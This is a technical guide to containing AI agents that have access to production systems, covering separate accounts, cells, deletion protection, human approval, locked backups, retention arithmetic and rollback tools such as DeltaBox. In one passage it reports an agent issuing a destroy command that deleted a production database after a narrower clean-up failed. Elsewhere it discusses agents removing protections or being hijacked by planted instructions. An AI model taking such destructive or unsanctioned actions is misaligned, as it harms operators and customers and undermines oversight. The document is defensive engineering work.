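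The rule is harder to follow when an agent writes code. The booking company's agent writes software that will run in production, so it has some control over production no matter how many accounts separate them. Code review makes this acceptable, but the separation is only as good as the review. Separate accounts still help because they leave the agent no other way to change production.

Separate accounts can also share a system that controls them all, such as an identity provider. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) points out that a code repository is only as secure as the identity provider its users sign in through. Likewise, five cloud accounts that share a sign-in system would be only as secure as that system.

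Cloud accounts usually belong to an organisation, a group of accounts managed together. AWS's *Best practices for a multi-account environment* recommends a single organisation so that administrators can apply one policy to every account, such as a ban on deleting logs. But whoever controls the organisation can also lift these restrictions everywhere, which is a good reason to consider keeping the recovery account outside it.

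### Cells

Accounts separate different kinds of work, but one production account may still serve every customer. Operators of large services can divide production into cells, each a complete copy of the service, with its own servers and database, that handles some of the customers. A router sends each request to the right cell, for example by customer number. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship.

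If customers are spread equally over 10 cells, a failure confined to one cell affects 10% of them, and with 100 cells it affects 1%. In *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023), AWS expects that dividing a service into cells will lower the average loss in practice, because small cells are easier to test and quicker to repair. If a service with *n* cells instead had *n* times as many failures, each with 1/*n* of the impact, the average loss would be unchanged. Many companies would still prefer ten failures that each affect a tenth of their customers to one that affects all of them.

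The 10% cap does not apply to anything the cells share, such as the router, which AWS describes as a single point of failure. The control plane is more dangerous when the threat is an agent, because it is used to create, move, update and remove cells. An agent with access to it could remove all ten cells with ten requests.

Suppose that 5% of harmful changes go through a shared system and hit every cell, while the rest stay in one. The average share of customers affected is then:

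*A* = 0.05 + 0.95 / *n*

This gives an average of 14.5% for 10 cells, about 6% for 100 and 5.1% for 1,000. Adding cells cannot bring the average below 5%, and the worst case is 100% however many there are. AWS designed cells mainly to contain overload and faulty software releases, and did not intend them to handle single points of failure. An operator who wants cells to contain an agent therefore has to give each agent credentials for only one cell and keep the shared control plane in the administration account.

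Changes should also reach one cell at a time. AWS releases software in waves so that staff can stop and reverse a bad release before it reaches most customers. The delay between waves has to be long enough for a fault to show. An hour is enough to reveal a crash, but at that pace a change that slowly corrupts records could reach all ten cells before anyone noticed.

Cells require more infrastructure, special tools and a router that someone has to build and maintain. AWS suggests them for services so critical that they must recover within 30 seconds of a failure and lose less than five seconds of data. The booking company is too small to need cells and benefits more from separate accounts.

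### Restraints that work without a person

An agent will still have some power over things that matter. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the fullest government guidance on managing that risk. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the American agencies CISA and NSA and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, choose safeguards to match, and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains."

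They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice to individuals in August after an incident with an agent. Letting an agent maintain a production system goes beyond that advice, as Anthropic has done with its own internal services.

Read-only access is the simplest restraint. An agent with it cannot delete anything, even if it misunderstands the task, and Anthropic thinks operators can deploy such an agent far more widely than one that writes to production. Claude could have identified Grigorev's duplicates with read-only access and given him a list of what to delete. This restraint fails if the agent finds a credential that permits more, and it does not stop the agent from disclosing what it reads. A badly written query can also slow down a live database, so it is safer to let the agent read a copy.

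Many agents have to write, but few need to delete. For those that don't, Claude Cowork has a folder setting that allows writing without deletion. But an agent that can edit a file can still erase its contents. Versioning protects against this by making a storage service keep the earlier contents whenever a file changes. Grigorev turned it on for his backup copies. This protection fails if the agent can delete old versions or shorten the time the service keeps them.

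Deletion protection is a setting on a resource, such as a database, that makes the service reject requests to delete it until someone turns the setting off. Grigorev has since enabled it in both Terraform and AWS. If it had been on in February, AWS would have rejected the request to delete the database, and he would have lost only servers and network settings, which he rebuilt fairly quickly. Deletion protection costs nothing and should be on for every production database, but it does not stop an agent from deleting the records inside.

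Grigorev acknowledges that anyone with the right permissions can turn the protection off with a command. This matters more for an agent than for a hurried person, because an agent that meets a refusal may well treat the protection as another obstacle to remove. Claude chose the destroy command after it could not finish the clean-up in a narrower way. Only an identity that the agent cannot use should be able to change the setting. The agencies also advise that agents should never be able to modify their own privileges.

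With delayed deletion, the cloud service takes the resource out of use at once but erases it only after a set period, during which the customer can cancel. This would have let Grigorev recover the database himself instead of waiting a day for AWS. Anything that depends on the resource stays down until somebody cancels the deletion, and the delay helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work, so seven days would be safer. The delay has to cover the resource's snapshots too, and the agent must not have permission to erase either one early.

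Operators can also limit how much an agent deletes in an hour. With a limit of 10 customer records an hour, an agent would need 1,000 hours, or nearly six weeks, to delete 10,000 records, which gives operators plenty of time to notice. But an agent can delete a whole database with a single request, so a limit that counts requests would allow it. The limit has to count the records or gigabytes deleted, including everything in a deleted database. It should also cover all agents together, because 200 agents with a limit of 10 each could delete 2,000 records an hour. An agent can still stay just below any limit, so a steady run of deletions should also trigger an alert.

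### Restraints that depend on a person

An agent can do useful work on production without permission to change it. The agent writes a proposal, and a pipeline lists what the proposal would create, change and delete. A person reads that list before the pipeline applies the proposal. Terraform produces such a list, called a plan. Grigorev now has Claude only prepare plans, and he reads each one and runs the commands himself.

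This works only if the reviewer sees the list of affected resources. In February, Grigorev stopped Claude the first time because he saw a long list of resources that made no sense. The second time, he judged a sentence explaining why the destroy command would be cleaner instead of a list. He would have been much more likely to stop it if he had seen the production database listed for deletion.

A reviewer may miss one deletion among 300 harmless changes in a plan, so the pipeline should list deletions first and reject any plan that deletes a database unless it has special approval. The infrastructure may also change between the review and the installation, so the pipeline should apply the exact plan that the reviewer saw and stop if that plan no longer fits the infrastructure. The agencies describe a similar danger when a system checks permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can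 later exploit the old decision.

Two-person approval requires two people to agree to a destructive action before it goes ahead. It protects against one careless or deceived reviewer, and against a subverted agent that controls one person's account. If each reviewer misses one harmful request in ten and they judge independently, both will miss one in 100, but if the second reviewer simply trusts the first, the rate stays close to one in ten. Each reviewer should see the list of affected resources rather than the agent's summary of it. The service that holds the data should enforce the rule, because otherwise the agent could bypass it. Small companies may not have a second reviewer available at night.

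For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents, and also from a person when the stakes are high. Using agents saves time, but copies of one model tend to fail together, so the agents' approval is a much weaker check than a second person's unless the agents run on different models and receive different information.

### Keeping approvals few

Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and they became less attentive as the requests increased. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users approved too much. Anthropic does not report what share of harmful requests users approved, which would be more informative.

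Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They were supervising the work as a whole rather than each step. This may be a sensible use of a person's time when mistakes are reversible, but it is risky with deletions, because the person has to notice a mistake before the command finishes, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

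Adding a sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes a day on 100 requests, or six seconds on each. With only 16 requests, the same ten minutes would allow more than 37 seconds for each. Nobody has shown that the developer would use the time to read more carefully, but six seconds is too short to check what a complicated command would delete.

Operators should therefore require few approvals and reserve them for irreversible actions. Other actions can run without approval within set limits, with a log and a way to undo them. SC Media's column on agent boundaries gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices. It may read financial records and propose corrections freely, but it needs separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details or make a payment.

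The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Their list of such actions includes system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress. But asking a person to approve every outgoing connection would again create a flood of requests, so a list of permitted destinations works better for routine traffic. The agencies also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. In one of their scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

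The booking company could apply these rules as follows:

| Action | Can the company reverse it? | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Create or delete machines in the agent account | Yes | Hourly limit and a log |
| Change staging | Yes, by reinstalling it | None beyond the log |
| Install new code in production | Usually, by reinstalling the old version | One engineer approves |
| Edit many bookings at once | Only from a backup | One engineer approves after seeing how many bookings would change |
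| Delete a production database | Only during the delay or from a backup | Deletion protection, seven-day delay and two people |
| Refund customers or email all of them | No | One person approves, with a limit on the total |
| Change permissions, deletion protection or retention periods | Yes, but perhaps too late | Only administrators can do it, without the agent |

The last row is strict because these changes look harmless when the agent makes them. An engineer can restore a shortened retention period in a minute, but the storage service may already have erased every backup older than the shorter limit.

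## Building backups the agent cannot delete, alter or outlast

When the limits on an agent fail, the operator needs backups that the agent could not damage. Keeping several copies does not guarantee this. In 2014, Code Spaces, a source-code hosting company, lost its backups within 12 hours, including some it called offsite.

*Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) preserves the company's closing notice. On 17 June, an attacker flooded Code Spaces' servers with traffic and demanded a large fee to stop. The attacker had also got into the company's Amazon control panel. Code Spaces changed its passwords, but the attacker had already created spare logins and began deleting things after noticing the attempt. By the time the company regained control, the attacker had deleted all of its disk snapshots, storage buckets and machine images, and some of its machines. The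 attacker did this through the control panel, without logging in to any of the machines.

Some customers' repositories survived on live disks, but every backup of them had disappeared. The company could not afford the recovery and refunds, so it closed.

### How often attackers go after backups

The best evidence on protecting backups comes from ransomware attacks, and most of it is published by companies that sell backup or security products. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, now sees attackers practising "recovery denial". These attackers target backup systems, identity services and the consoles that manage virtual machines, so that victims struggle to restore their systems even when they have backups.

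Estimates of how often attackers target backups vary widely. TechNewsWorld's *Ransomware Gangs Targeting Backups To Maximize Payoffs* reports that in a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of ransomware victims said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups. Elastio's *The 2026 DBIR Makes Recovery Your Ransomware Plan*, a vendor's blog post, adds that 57% of those attempts succeeded, which would mean about 54% of all victims had compromised backups. Newer figures from Rubrik, which sells backup software, look much lower. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Recovery Takes 20 Days for the Typical Victim, Report Finds* (2026), attackers tried to log in to the backup console in at least 7% of the recovery cases Rubrik studied. Rubrik also detected 21% of known ransomware groups in its customers' backup environments, and those groups accounted for 62% of publicly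 reported attacks.

Sophos asked victims whether attackers had tried to compromise their backups in any way, while Rubrik's 7% covers only attempts to log in to one console, and only those that left a trace. Attackers probably go after any backup they can easily reach, but less often break into a separate backup system.

It is also unclear whether victims are getting better at recovering. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 66% of victims with encrypted data used backups to recover it, up from 54% a year earlier. But *Ransomware attacks rise as backup recovery worsens* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in a survey by the research firm Omdia and the backup vendor Object First, only 39% of victims recovered at least three-quarters of their data, down from 57%. The two surveys covered different countries and company sizes. Omdia also found that 93% of technology leaders considered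 it critical to have backups that not even an administrator can change, which Object First sells, but only 16% said they had them.

Cohesity's *Ransomware vs. the last line of defense* (2026) provides laboratory evidence that locked backups work. The company ran 53 families of ransomware against its own backup products, and none altered a locked snapshot. But Cohesity sells these products, and it tested them against malware rather than a patient attacker with an administrator's password. An agent may be more like that attacker.

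### Eight ways to lose a backup

An agent can make a backup useless without opening the file. It may be enough to change a setting, delete a key or wait.

| How the backup is lost | What the agent could do | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Delete the copies or the storage that holds them | Write-once retention, and copies that a separate identity makes |
| Overwriting | Store a damaged file under the same name | Versioning, which keeps the earlier file |
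| Shortened retention | Change 35 days to one, so that the storage service erases the rest | A lock that nobody can shorten |
| Loss of the key | Delete the key that decrypts the copies | Another copy of the key, held elsewhere |
| Account closure or lock-out | Close the account or remove everyone's access to it | A copy with another provider or offline |
| Full storage | Rewrite so much data that new copies no longer fit | Spare capacity, and an alert on the size of each copy |
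| Silent failure | Block the backup job, or leave a broken one alone | An alert when no copy arrives |
| Expiry | Damage the data and wait until the last clean copy expires | Longer retention and earlier detection |

The first three defences depend on which system makes the copies. Many backup systems use a push design, in which software on the production machine sends data to the store using a credential that an agent on the same machine may find. Cohesity warns that backup software running inside the system it protects has the same blast radius as that system. In a pull design, a job in the recovery account signs in to production and copies the data, so production never holds a credential for the store.

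The booking company's nightly job already works this way. The drawback is that the recovery account can read all of production, which makes it a target for data thieves. Its job should therefore have read-only access and do nothing but copy. If only a push design is possible, the production machine's credential should allow it to add new copies but not to read, replace or delete old ones.

### Locks and their exceptions

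Write-once retention varies in strength, and the exceptions matter as much as the lock. Amazon's storage service, S3, is a useful example because its documentation spells them out. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the feature works only with versioning turned on, and each lock protects one version of a file until a set date. It has two modes:

- In governance mode, most users cannot delete or overwrite the version, but anyone with a special permission can bypass the lock.
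- In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version or shorten its retention period, including the root user, who has full control of the account. The only way to remove it early is to close the whole AWS account.

Governance mode suits trying out a retention period because mistakes are easy to correct. It is a weak defence against an agent because it works only while nobody within the agent's reach has the bypass permission. The AWS web console also sends the bypass request automatically, so an administrator with that permission can delete a locked backup there without meaning to override the lock. Backups that must survive a subverted agent should be in compliance mode.

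A storage bucket can have a default retention period, but whoever uploads a file can choose a different one for that file. An agent that could change the backup job might store every future copy with a one-day retention period. AWS lets customers set a minimum period to prevent this. They should also set a maximum, or someone could lock a huge file for decades and the company would have to keep paying to store it.

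A locked file can also look deleted. When S3 receives an ordinary delete request, it reports success and adds a marker that hides the file, but it keeps the locked version. Someone can also store a newer, damaged version under the same name. In either case, a restore script that fetches the latest version would find nothing or the wrong data, so the restore instructions should explain how to find earlier versions.

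AWS also sells a backup service that groups copies into vaults and can lock a whole vault. In compliance mode, AWS requires a grace period of at least three days, during which the customer can still remove the lock. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove it. If the customer never sets a date for the lock to become permanent, AWS says that anyone with the right permission can remove it at any time. A team that turns on a vault lock should check on that date that the lock has become permanent, and treat the vault as unprotected until then.

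### Keys and lost access

The booking company keeps the key to its backups in the recovery account, where an agent in production cannot delete it, but losing that account would mean losing the key too. NCSC suggests printing a master key as text or a QR code and putting it in a safe. A 256-bit key, a common size, is only 64 hexadecimal characters long. Anyone with both the printed key and the backup files can read the backups, so the paper needs the same care as the copies.

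The NCSC recommends forbidding any policy that allows access through only one account, so that an attacker can't lock the owner out. It also suggests agreeing a passphrase with the provider in advance and keeping it on paper, so that staff can prove their identity by telephone if every company account is unavailable.

AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a product that addresses several of these problems. The air gap is logical, meaning that accounts and permissions separate the backup copies from the customer's other systems, but all of them still run on AWS's network. The backup service keeps the copies in its own account, encrypts them with a key that AWS owns, and locks them in compliance mode. A customer can share the vault with an account in another organisation and restore from there.

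If an attacker takes over the customer's account, AWS explains that the copies in the vault would survive, but the customer would need help from AWS Support to get back in. Customers can avoid this by naming several people in advance who can jointly approve access from outside that account. A small company should arrange this early. Grigorev had to pay for a better support plan at midnight before AWS would help him quickly.

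When AWS holds the key, the customer cannot lose or delete it, but also cannot decrypt the copies without AWS. Such a vault is therefore a poor choice for a company's only backup.

### Separate control

Administrators have long used the 3-2-1 rule, which calls for three copies of the data on two different media, with one copy offsite. Network Computing's *Code Spaces* argues that the company Code Spaces broke this rule even though it had copies it called offsite, because anyone with access to one console could delete everything. Moving the copies to another Amazon region would not have helped.

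The rule dates from a time when fire and failing disks were the main worries, and distance protects against both. The NCSC points out, in advice that New Business reprinted, that the rule doesn't require any copy to be offline. When the threat is an agent with valid credentials, it is more useful to check, for each pair of copies, whether any one account, person, key or company could destroy both. If so, the pair counts as one copy against that threat.

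Australia's financial regulator, APRA, asks for something similar. It told banks and pension funds in a 2024 letter that no single account or person should be able to change or delete both production and its backups, according to iTnews' *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls*. The letter came a few weeks after Google Cloud deleted the systems of the Australian pension fund UniSuper, though APRA did not connect the two.

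### What happened at UniSuper

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud to a field left blank during setup. Google staff set up the cloud with an internal tool in early 2023, and because the field was blank, the tool set a fixed term of one year. When the year ended, Google's system deleted the cloud without warning UniSuper, because Google sends warnings only when customers request a deletion.

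Accounts differ on how much was deleted. In a joint statement with Google Cloud's chief executive on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said that the fund kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion hit both. *An implausible planning scenario* (2024), in Investment Magazine, quotes UniSuper's chief executive as saying that it "wiped both clouds". Google's review of 24 May describes damage to one of several private clouds, in a single region, so the company narrowed its account within about two weeks. The review is more technical and came after an investigation, but Google also had an interest in making the incident sound small.

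Sources also disagree about the backups. ITPro's *‘Multi-cloud all the way’* reported that Google had deleted UniSuper's account "complete with backups", and The Pragmatic Engineer credited the fund's survival to a third party's copy alone. According to Google, backups in its ordinary storage service, in the same region as the deleted systems, survived, and both they and third-party backup software were instrumental in the recovery. UniSuper's statement mentions only its backups with another provider. iTnews later amended its article because Google and UniSuper both wanted to stress that the backups inside Google had helped.

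Both sets of backups probably helped UniSuper recover, but nobody has published enough to show whether the fund could have managed with only one. The copies in Google's storage survived, even though they were close by, because the automatic deletion applied to a different service. The duplicates in the private cloud were further apart, but the same fault affected them. UniSuper could not have known in advance which of Google's services would share a fault, and that is a good reason to keep one copy with another company.

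Recovery was slow even with good backups. UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024) shows that the fund first told members about the problem on 2 May, let them log in again on 9 May and restored the last service on 15 May. The teams had to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, along with their network and security settings.

A smaller company can get the same separation more cheaply. The booking company's 500 GB fits on one portable disk. Every week, an administrator could copy the database to a disk, disconnect the disk and lock it in a safe, where no agent or cloud provider could delete it. Restoring from it would be slower, since uploading 500 GB at 100 megabits per second takes about 11 hours. The administrator should make the copy from a clean computer, because any software running on that computer could alter or erase the disk while it is connected.

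### How long to keep each copy

Clean copies also have to be kept for longer than it takes someone to notice that an agent is quietly damaging the data.

Suppose the job makes a copy every *I* days and the store keeps each one for *R* days. Somebody notices the harm *D* days after it begins. In the worst case, the harm begins just before the next copy is due, so the last clean copy is already almost *I* days old. By the time somebody notices, it is almost *D* + *I* days old. A clean copy is therefore certain to exist only if:

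*D* + *I* ≤ *R*

The booking company makes daily copies and keeps each for 35 days, so it has 34 days to notice any harm while a clean copy is sure to exist. Between 34 and 35 days, whether a clean copy remains depends on the time of day the harm began, and after 35 days no clean copy is left.

Missed backups reduce this margin. If the job fails for three nights in a row just before the harm begins, the gap between copies grows from one day to four, and the company has only 31 days to notice the harm. The same formula applies to weekly disks. With two disks in rotation, the administrator overwrites each one after 14 days, which leaves only seven days to notice, compared with 28 days if there are five disks.

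The copies also keep expiring while the team investigates. Rubrik found that recovery from ransomware took a median of 20 days. If the booking company needed 20 days to find and restore the right copy, it would have to notice the harm within 14 days to be certain of still having a clean copy at the end. To keep clean copies from expiring, the backup administrators should extend the lock on every copy as soon as anybody suspects a compromise. In S3, people can extend a compliance lock but not shorten it. They can also place a legal hold, which has no end date, but anyone with the right permission can remove it.

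An operator has to guess *D*, and the guess may be far too low. Cohesity mentions two espionage tools whose users stayed hidden for hundreds of days. The NCSC's example schedule allows for this by keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year. The monthly copies leave about 334 days to notice the harm. A company that restored a monthly copy could lose up to a month of good work from before the harm, plus everything since, but this is much better than having no clean copy.

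### When storage runs out

Keeping 35 full copies of the 500 GB booking database would take 17,500 GB. Most backup software saves space by storing one full copy and then only the changes. With 10 GB of changes a day, the company needs 500 + 35 × 10 = 850 GB. Twelve full monthly copies would add 6,000 GB.

Each day's changes are useless without the full copy they build on, so the lock on the full copy has to last as long as any later copy depends on it. S3 has a setting for this, called variable retention, which keeps a file locked while a hold is on and for a period chosen in advance after someone releases the hold. If that period is 35 days, an attacker who released the hold would still have to wait 35 days to delete the file.

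Software without such a feature may have to start a new set with a full copy every 35 days and keep the old set until its last daily copy expires. The store would then need up to 1,680 GB, about twice the original figure. An operator who budgets only for the smaller figure would have no room for the second full copy when it is due after 35 days.

An agent can use up the space much faster. If it rewrites the whole database every day, each copy adds 500 GB instead of 10. The agent could be doing this maliciously, or it could be harmlessly converting every record to a new format each night. After 35 days the store would hold 18,000 GB, about 21 times the normal amount. If the store had a limit of 2,000 GB, the third copy would no longer fit. The backup software would then either stop making copies or, if it were badly configured, delete the oldest ones to make room. A lock prevents the software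 from deleting old copies, but new copies would still stop. With cloud storage, which rarely fills up, the company would get a very large bill instead.

The same rewriting makes the attack easy to detect. The booking company could set an alert for any daily copy above 50 GB, five times the usual size. The alert would also reveal ransomware that encrypts the database all at once, but not an agent that changes a few records a night.

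### Alerts and logs

Backups can also stop without an attack. For example, AWS Backup rejects any backup job whose retention period falls outside a locked vault's limits. A team could tighten those limits and discover months later that no copies had arrived since the change.

A backup job cannot send an alert if it never runs. A separate program, running where the agent cannot disable it, should check for a new copy by a set time and send an alert if there is none. The NCSC also wants alerts for mass deletion requests and for attempts to change retention periods, encryption or administrator accounts, whether or not they succeed. A failed attempt to delete a locked backup does no damage, but it may be the clearest warning a company gets that its agent is subverted. The alerts have to arrive by a route that works when the company's own systems are compromised, such as a text message to an administrator's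 phone.

Working out when the harm began also requires logs that the agent could not edit. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A simple way to build one is to have the log collector close a file every few minutes and store it in the recovery account under a compliance lock. An agent could then falsify only the entries it wrote itself or those the collector had not yet stored.

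Some logs can also reveal tampering mathematically. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes. The log stores with each entry *e*ₙ a code *h*ₙ, computed from that entry and the previous code:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

If someone alters an old entry, every later code stops matching. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the codes, so the operator should regularly save the latest one somewhere else. This method detects changes but does not undo them, and it cannot show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. Logs also need to last at least as long as the oldest backup.

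### Objections to locked backups

A lock guarantees only that a copy has not changed since the backup job stored it, so it preserves bad data too. In Cohesity's tests, some backup jobs failed at once, some finished normally, and some finished successfully while storing encrypted or corrupted data. Cohesity considers the last outcome the most dangerous, because the records show a successful backup and nobody looks further. Operators still need a long enough backup history and practice in restoring from it. In a survey by the backup vendor Veeam, nine in ten security leaders thought they could recover quickly, but only 28% fully restored their data after ransomware, according to ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery*.

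Erasure is a harder problem because data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR often entitle people to have their personal data deleted, and nobody can delete one customer from a copy in compliance mode. The booking company could remove the customer from the live database at once, let the locked copies expire within 35 days, and keep a list of deleted customer numbers so that staff can repeat the deletions after any restore. Whether this satisfies the law depends on the country and the kind of data, so the company should get legal advice before choosing a retention period.

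Another approach is to encrypt each customer's records with a separate key, so that deleting the key makes every copy of those records unreadable. However, an agent that could delete the keys could make all customers' records unreadable. Delaying each key's deletion by a week or two would reduce this danger while still allowing a customer's records to be erased.

Long retention makes the conflict worse. A year of monthly copies would keep a departed customer's bookings for months after the company had promised to delete them. The company could reasonably keep the bookings for 35 days and the source code, system images and settings for a year. The code, images and settings contain little personal data and take up little space, and a patient agent would probably hide a change in them. The company would accept that damage to the bookings might be permanent if nobody noticed it within 35 days.

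Locks can also make a mistake expensive. In the support thread *job retention forever in compliance vault lock*, an AWS customer had locked backups indefinitely. The reply was that only closing the account would remove the lock, which would also delete all the backups. It's safer to start with a short retention period in governance mode, check a few copies and their cost, and then switch to compliance mode.

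The main limit of backups is that they don't protect against data theft. S-RM, which responds to security incidents, found that 30% of ransomware victims with fully usable backups still paid the ransom, according to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply*. Attackers had stolen data in 80% of the cases, and victims often paid to keep it private.

### Agents with access to the backup system

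Some vendors now connect AI agents to backup systems. Help Net Security's *Druva helps restore AI agents without rolling back entire environments* describes two connections from Druva, a backup company. The first gives information about backup health, available recovery points and failed jobs to Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems. The agent can then find unprotected systems and "suggest or take next steps". The second lets administrators retry failed backups from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The announcement does not mention permission to delete backups, but it does not specify the next steps either.

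These products could be useful, since an agent that notices a failed job overnight and reruns it can keep the company from unknowingly going without a backup. But connecting an agent to the backup system also gives attackers a new way to reach the backups. In a survey by the security company Semperis, 44% of ransomware victims said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The survey comes from a vendor and "exploited" could mean many things, so the figure is only a rough indication that attackers look for such routes.

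Before connecting an agent, an operator should find out exactly which permissions it would receive and grant them one at a time.

| Permission | Harm a subverted agent could do with it | Sensible setting |
|---|---|---|
| See when backups ran and whether they succeeded | Learn when clean copies will expire | Allow |
| Retry a failed backup | Fill the store with damaged copies | Allow a few retries a day |
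| Read the copies | Disclose customer records, including deleted ones | Refuse |
| Restore into a new, isolated environment | Create a second set of live customer data | Allow if the agent cannot read the result |
| Restore over the live system | Replace current data with old data | Require a person's approval |
| Pause backups, shorten retention or delete copies | Remove the means of recovery | Refuse |

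Restoring a backup can destroy as much data as a deletion, even though its purpose is repair. If an agent restored a 30-day-old copy over the booking company's live database, the database would lose a month of bookings. The nightly copies would still contain most of them, provided the agent had no permission to change or delete those copies.

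## Undoing an agent's actions within a session

Suppose the booking company's agent rewrites the wrong configuration file at 3 p.m. The newest copy in the recovery account dates from the night before. Restoring it would discard everything the agent had done correctly since the morning, and a backup administrator would have to fetch it. Rolling the agent's environment back to a snapshot from a few minutes earlier is much easier. It usually takes seconds or less, and whoever is supervising the agent can start it without help.

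Snapshots make undo quick and convenient because they are close to the agent, but for the same reason they cannot replace backups. An agent that controls its machine can usually delete the snapshots stored there. Disk faults are also a danger. In Btrfs, a Linux file system, a snapshot and its original at first share the same blocks on the disk, so damage to those blocks ruins both. According to its documentation, "a snapshot is not a backup". The PocketOS backups had a similar weakness because they were in the volume that the agent deleted. Snapshots are still useful for making backups, since a snapshot that nobody writes to is a stable image to copy, according to Oracle's *Managing Subvolumes and Snapshots*.

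A rollback also requires somebody to notice the mistake in time and pick a snapshot that predates it. With a hijacked agent, it is hard to be sure that a snapshot predates the attack. Rolling back to a snapshot taken after the agent read the attacker's instructions would restore those instructions too. Recovery after a compromise therefore needs a different procedure.

### Git and copy-on-write snapshots

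The simplest way to undo an agent's changes to code is with Git, which most developers use to record versions of their files. The developer or the agent records a version, called a commit, before starting a task. If the work goes wrong, a Git reset returns the recorded files to their state in that commit. The reset does not remove new files that Git was never told to record, or undo changes to installed packages, databases or running programs.

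Some agents record versions automatically in a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own history. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two such agents. Cline, a coding agent, saves the whole project folder after each file change or terminal command. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves the folder before it writes a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive. By default, Hermes leaves out files larger than 10 MB and keeps at most 20 versions per project.

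Other built-in undo features cover less. According to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, the undo in its toolkit for building agents tracks only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. It does not reverse changes made to files through shell commands or restore deleted folders. This gap is serious because one shell command can delete a whole project. In Claude Code, the undo also skips links to files stored elsewhere, and Anthropic tells users that it does not replace version control.

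Copy-on-write snapshots catch every change to the files they cover, whichever program makes it. One common design works in layers:

1. The file system freezes the current files so that nothing can change them.
2. It puts an empty, writable layer on top.
3. When a program changes a file, the file system copies the affected part into the new layer and changes the copy.
4. To roll back, the file system discards the new layer, and the frozen files reappear.

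A snapshot takes almost no time or space to create, however large the files are, because it copies nothing at the start. About 10 GB of the booking company's 500 GB database changes each day, so a snapshot of it would take up about 10 GB after a day.

### Running programs

A running program keeps some of its data in memory, which a file snapshot does not include. Suppose the agent starts a test server that loads a file of 100 bookings into memory and writes its whole list back to the file after every change. The agent takes a snapshot of the files, then cancels 40 bookings by mistake, leaving 60 in both the file and the server's memory.

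The agent rolls back the files. The bookings file contains 100 bookings again, but the server still has 60 in memory. When the next booking arrives, the server adds it to the list in memory and writes 61 bookings to the file. The 40 restored bookings are lost again, although the rollback worked and nobody has given a wrong command since.

Restarting the server would fix this by making it read the file again, but it would also lose whatever existed only in memory, such as a long debugging session. The agent can recreate that by repeating all its earlier commands, which is slow. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that copying the files back and repeating the commands took 14.2 seconds on average in tests, and that copying accounted for only 4% of that time. Rolling back the program without its files causes the opposite problem, because the program expects files that have since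 changed or disappeared.

The safest method is to save files and memory at the same moment and restore them together. CRIU, a Linux tool, can write a running program's memory and list of open files to disk and later recreate the program from them. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that pairs CRIU with a file snapshot. CRIU can normally save just the changes since the last snapshot, but after a rollback it has to save everything again. *Planarian* includes a way to avoid this full save, so repeated rollbacks take less work.

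### DeltaBox

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that try several solutions to a problem and keep returning to earlier points. They found that an agent repairing software changed an average of 12.2% of its program's memory and about 0.005% of its files in each step, so DeltaBox saves only the changes.

For files, DeltaBox uses layers like those described above, but it can switch them while programs have files open, which the standard Linux version cannot do. For memory, it creates a frozen duplicate of the running program. The duplicate is quick to make because it shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. To roll back, DeltaBox stops the current program, switches the file layers and starts a new program from the frozen duplicate. The new program receives no commands until its files and memory are in place. DeltaBox also uses CRIU to write a copy to disk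 in the background, in case it has to remove the duplicate to free memory.

The tests used software projects from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults for agents to repair. Each run had 30 rounds, with an average of 26.4 snapshots and 27.8 rollbacks. A snapshot took 10.83 milliseconds and caused no delay because it ran while the agent was waiting for the model. A rollback took an average of 1.86 milliseconds from a frozen duplicate and 9.29 milliseconds from the copy on disk. DeltaBox must use the slower method for programs that still have several threads or child processes running when it takes the snapshot.

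The table compares DeltaBox with other methods. Dong and colleagues measured the E2B and DeltaBox figures on their own server and gave approximate ranges for the other methods.

| Method | What it returns | Time to take a snapshot | Time to roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Git working folder | Files | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Full copy of the folder | Files | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Copy-on-write snapshot (Btrfs) | Files | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
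| Virtual machine snapshot (E2B) | Files and memory | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Project files and memory | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

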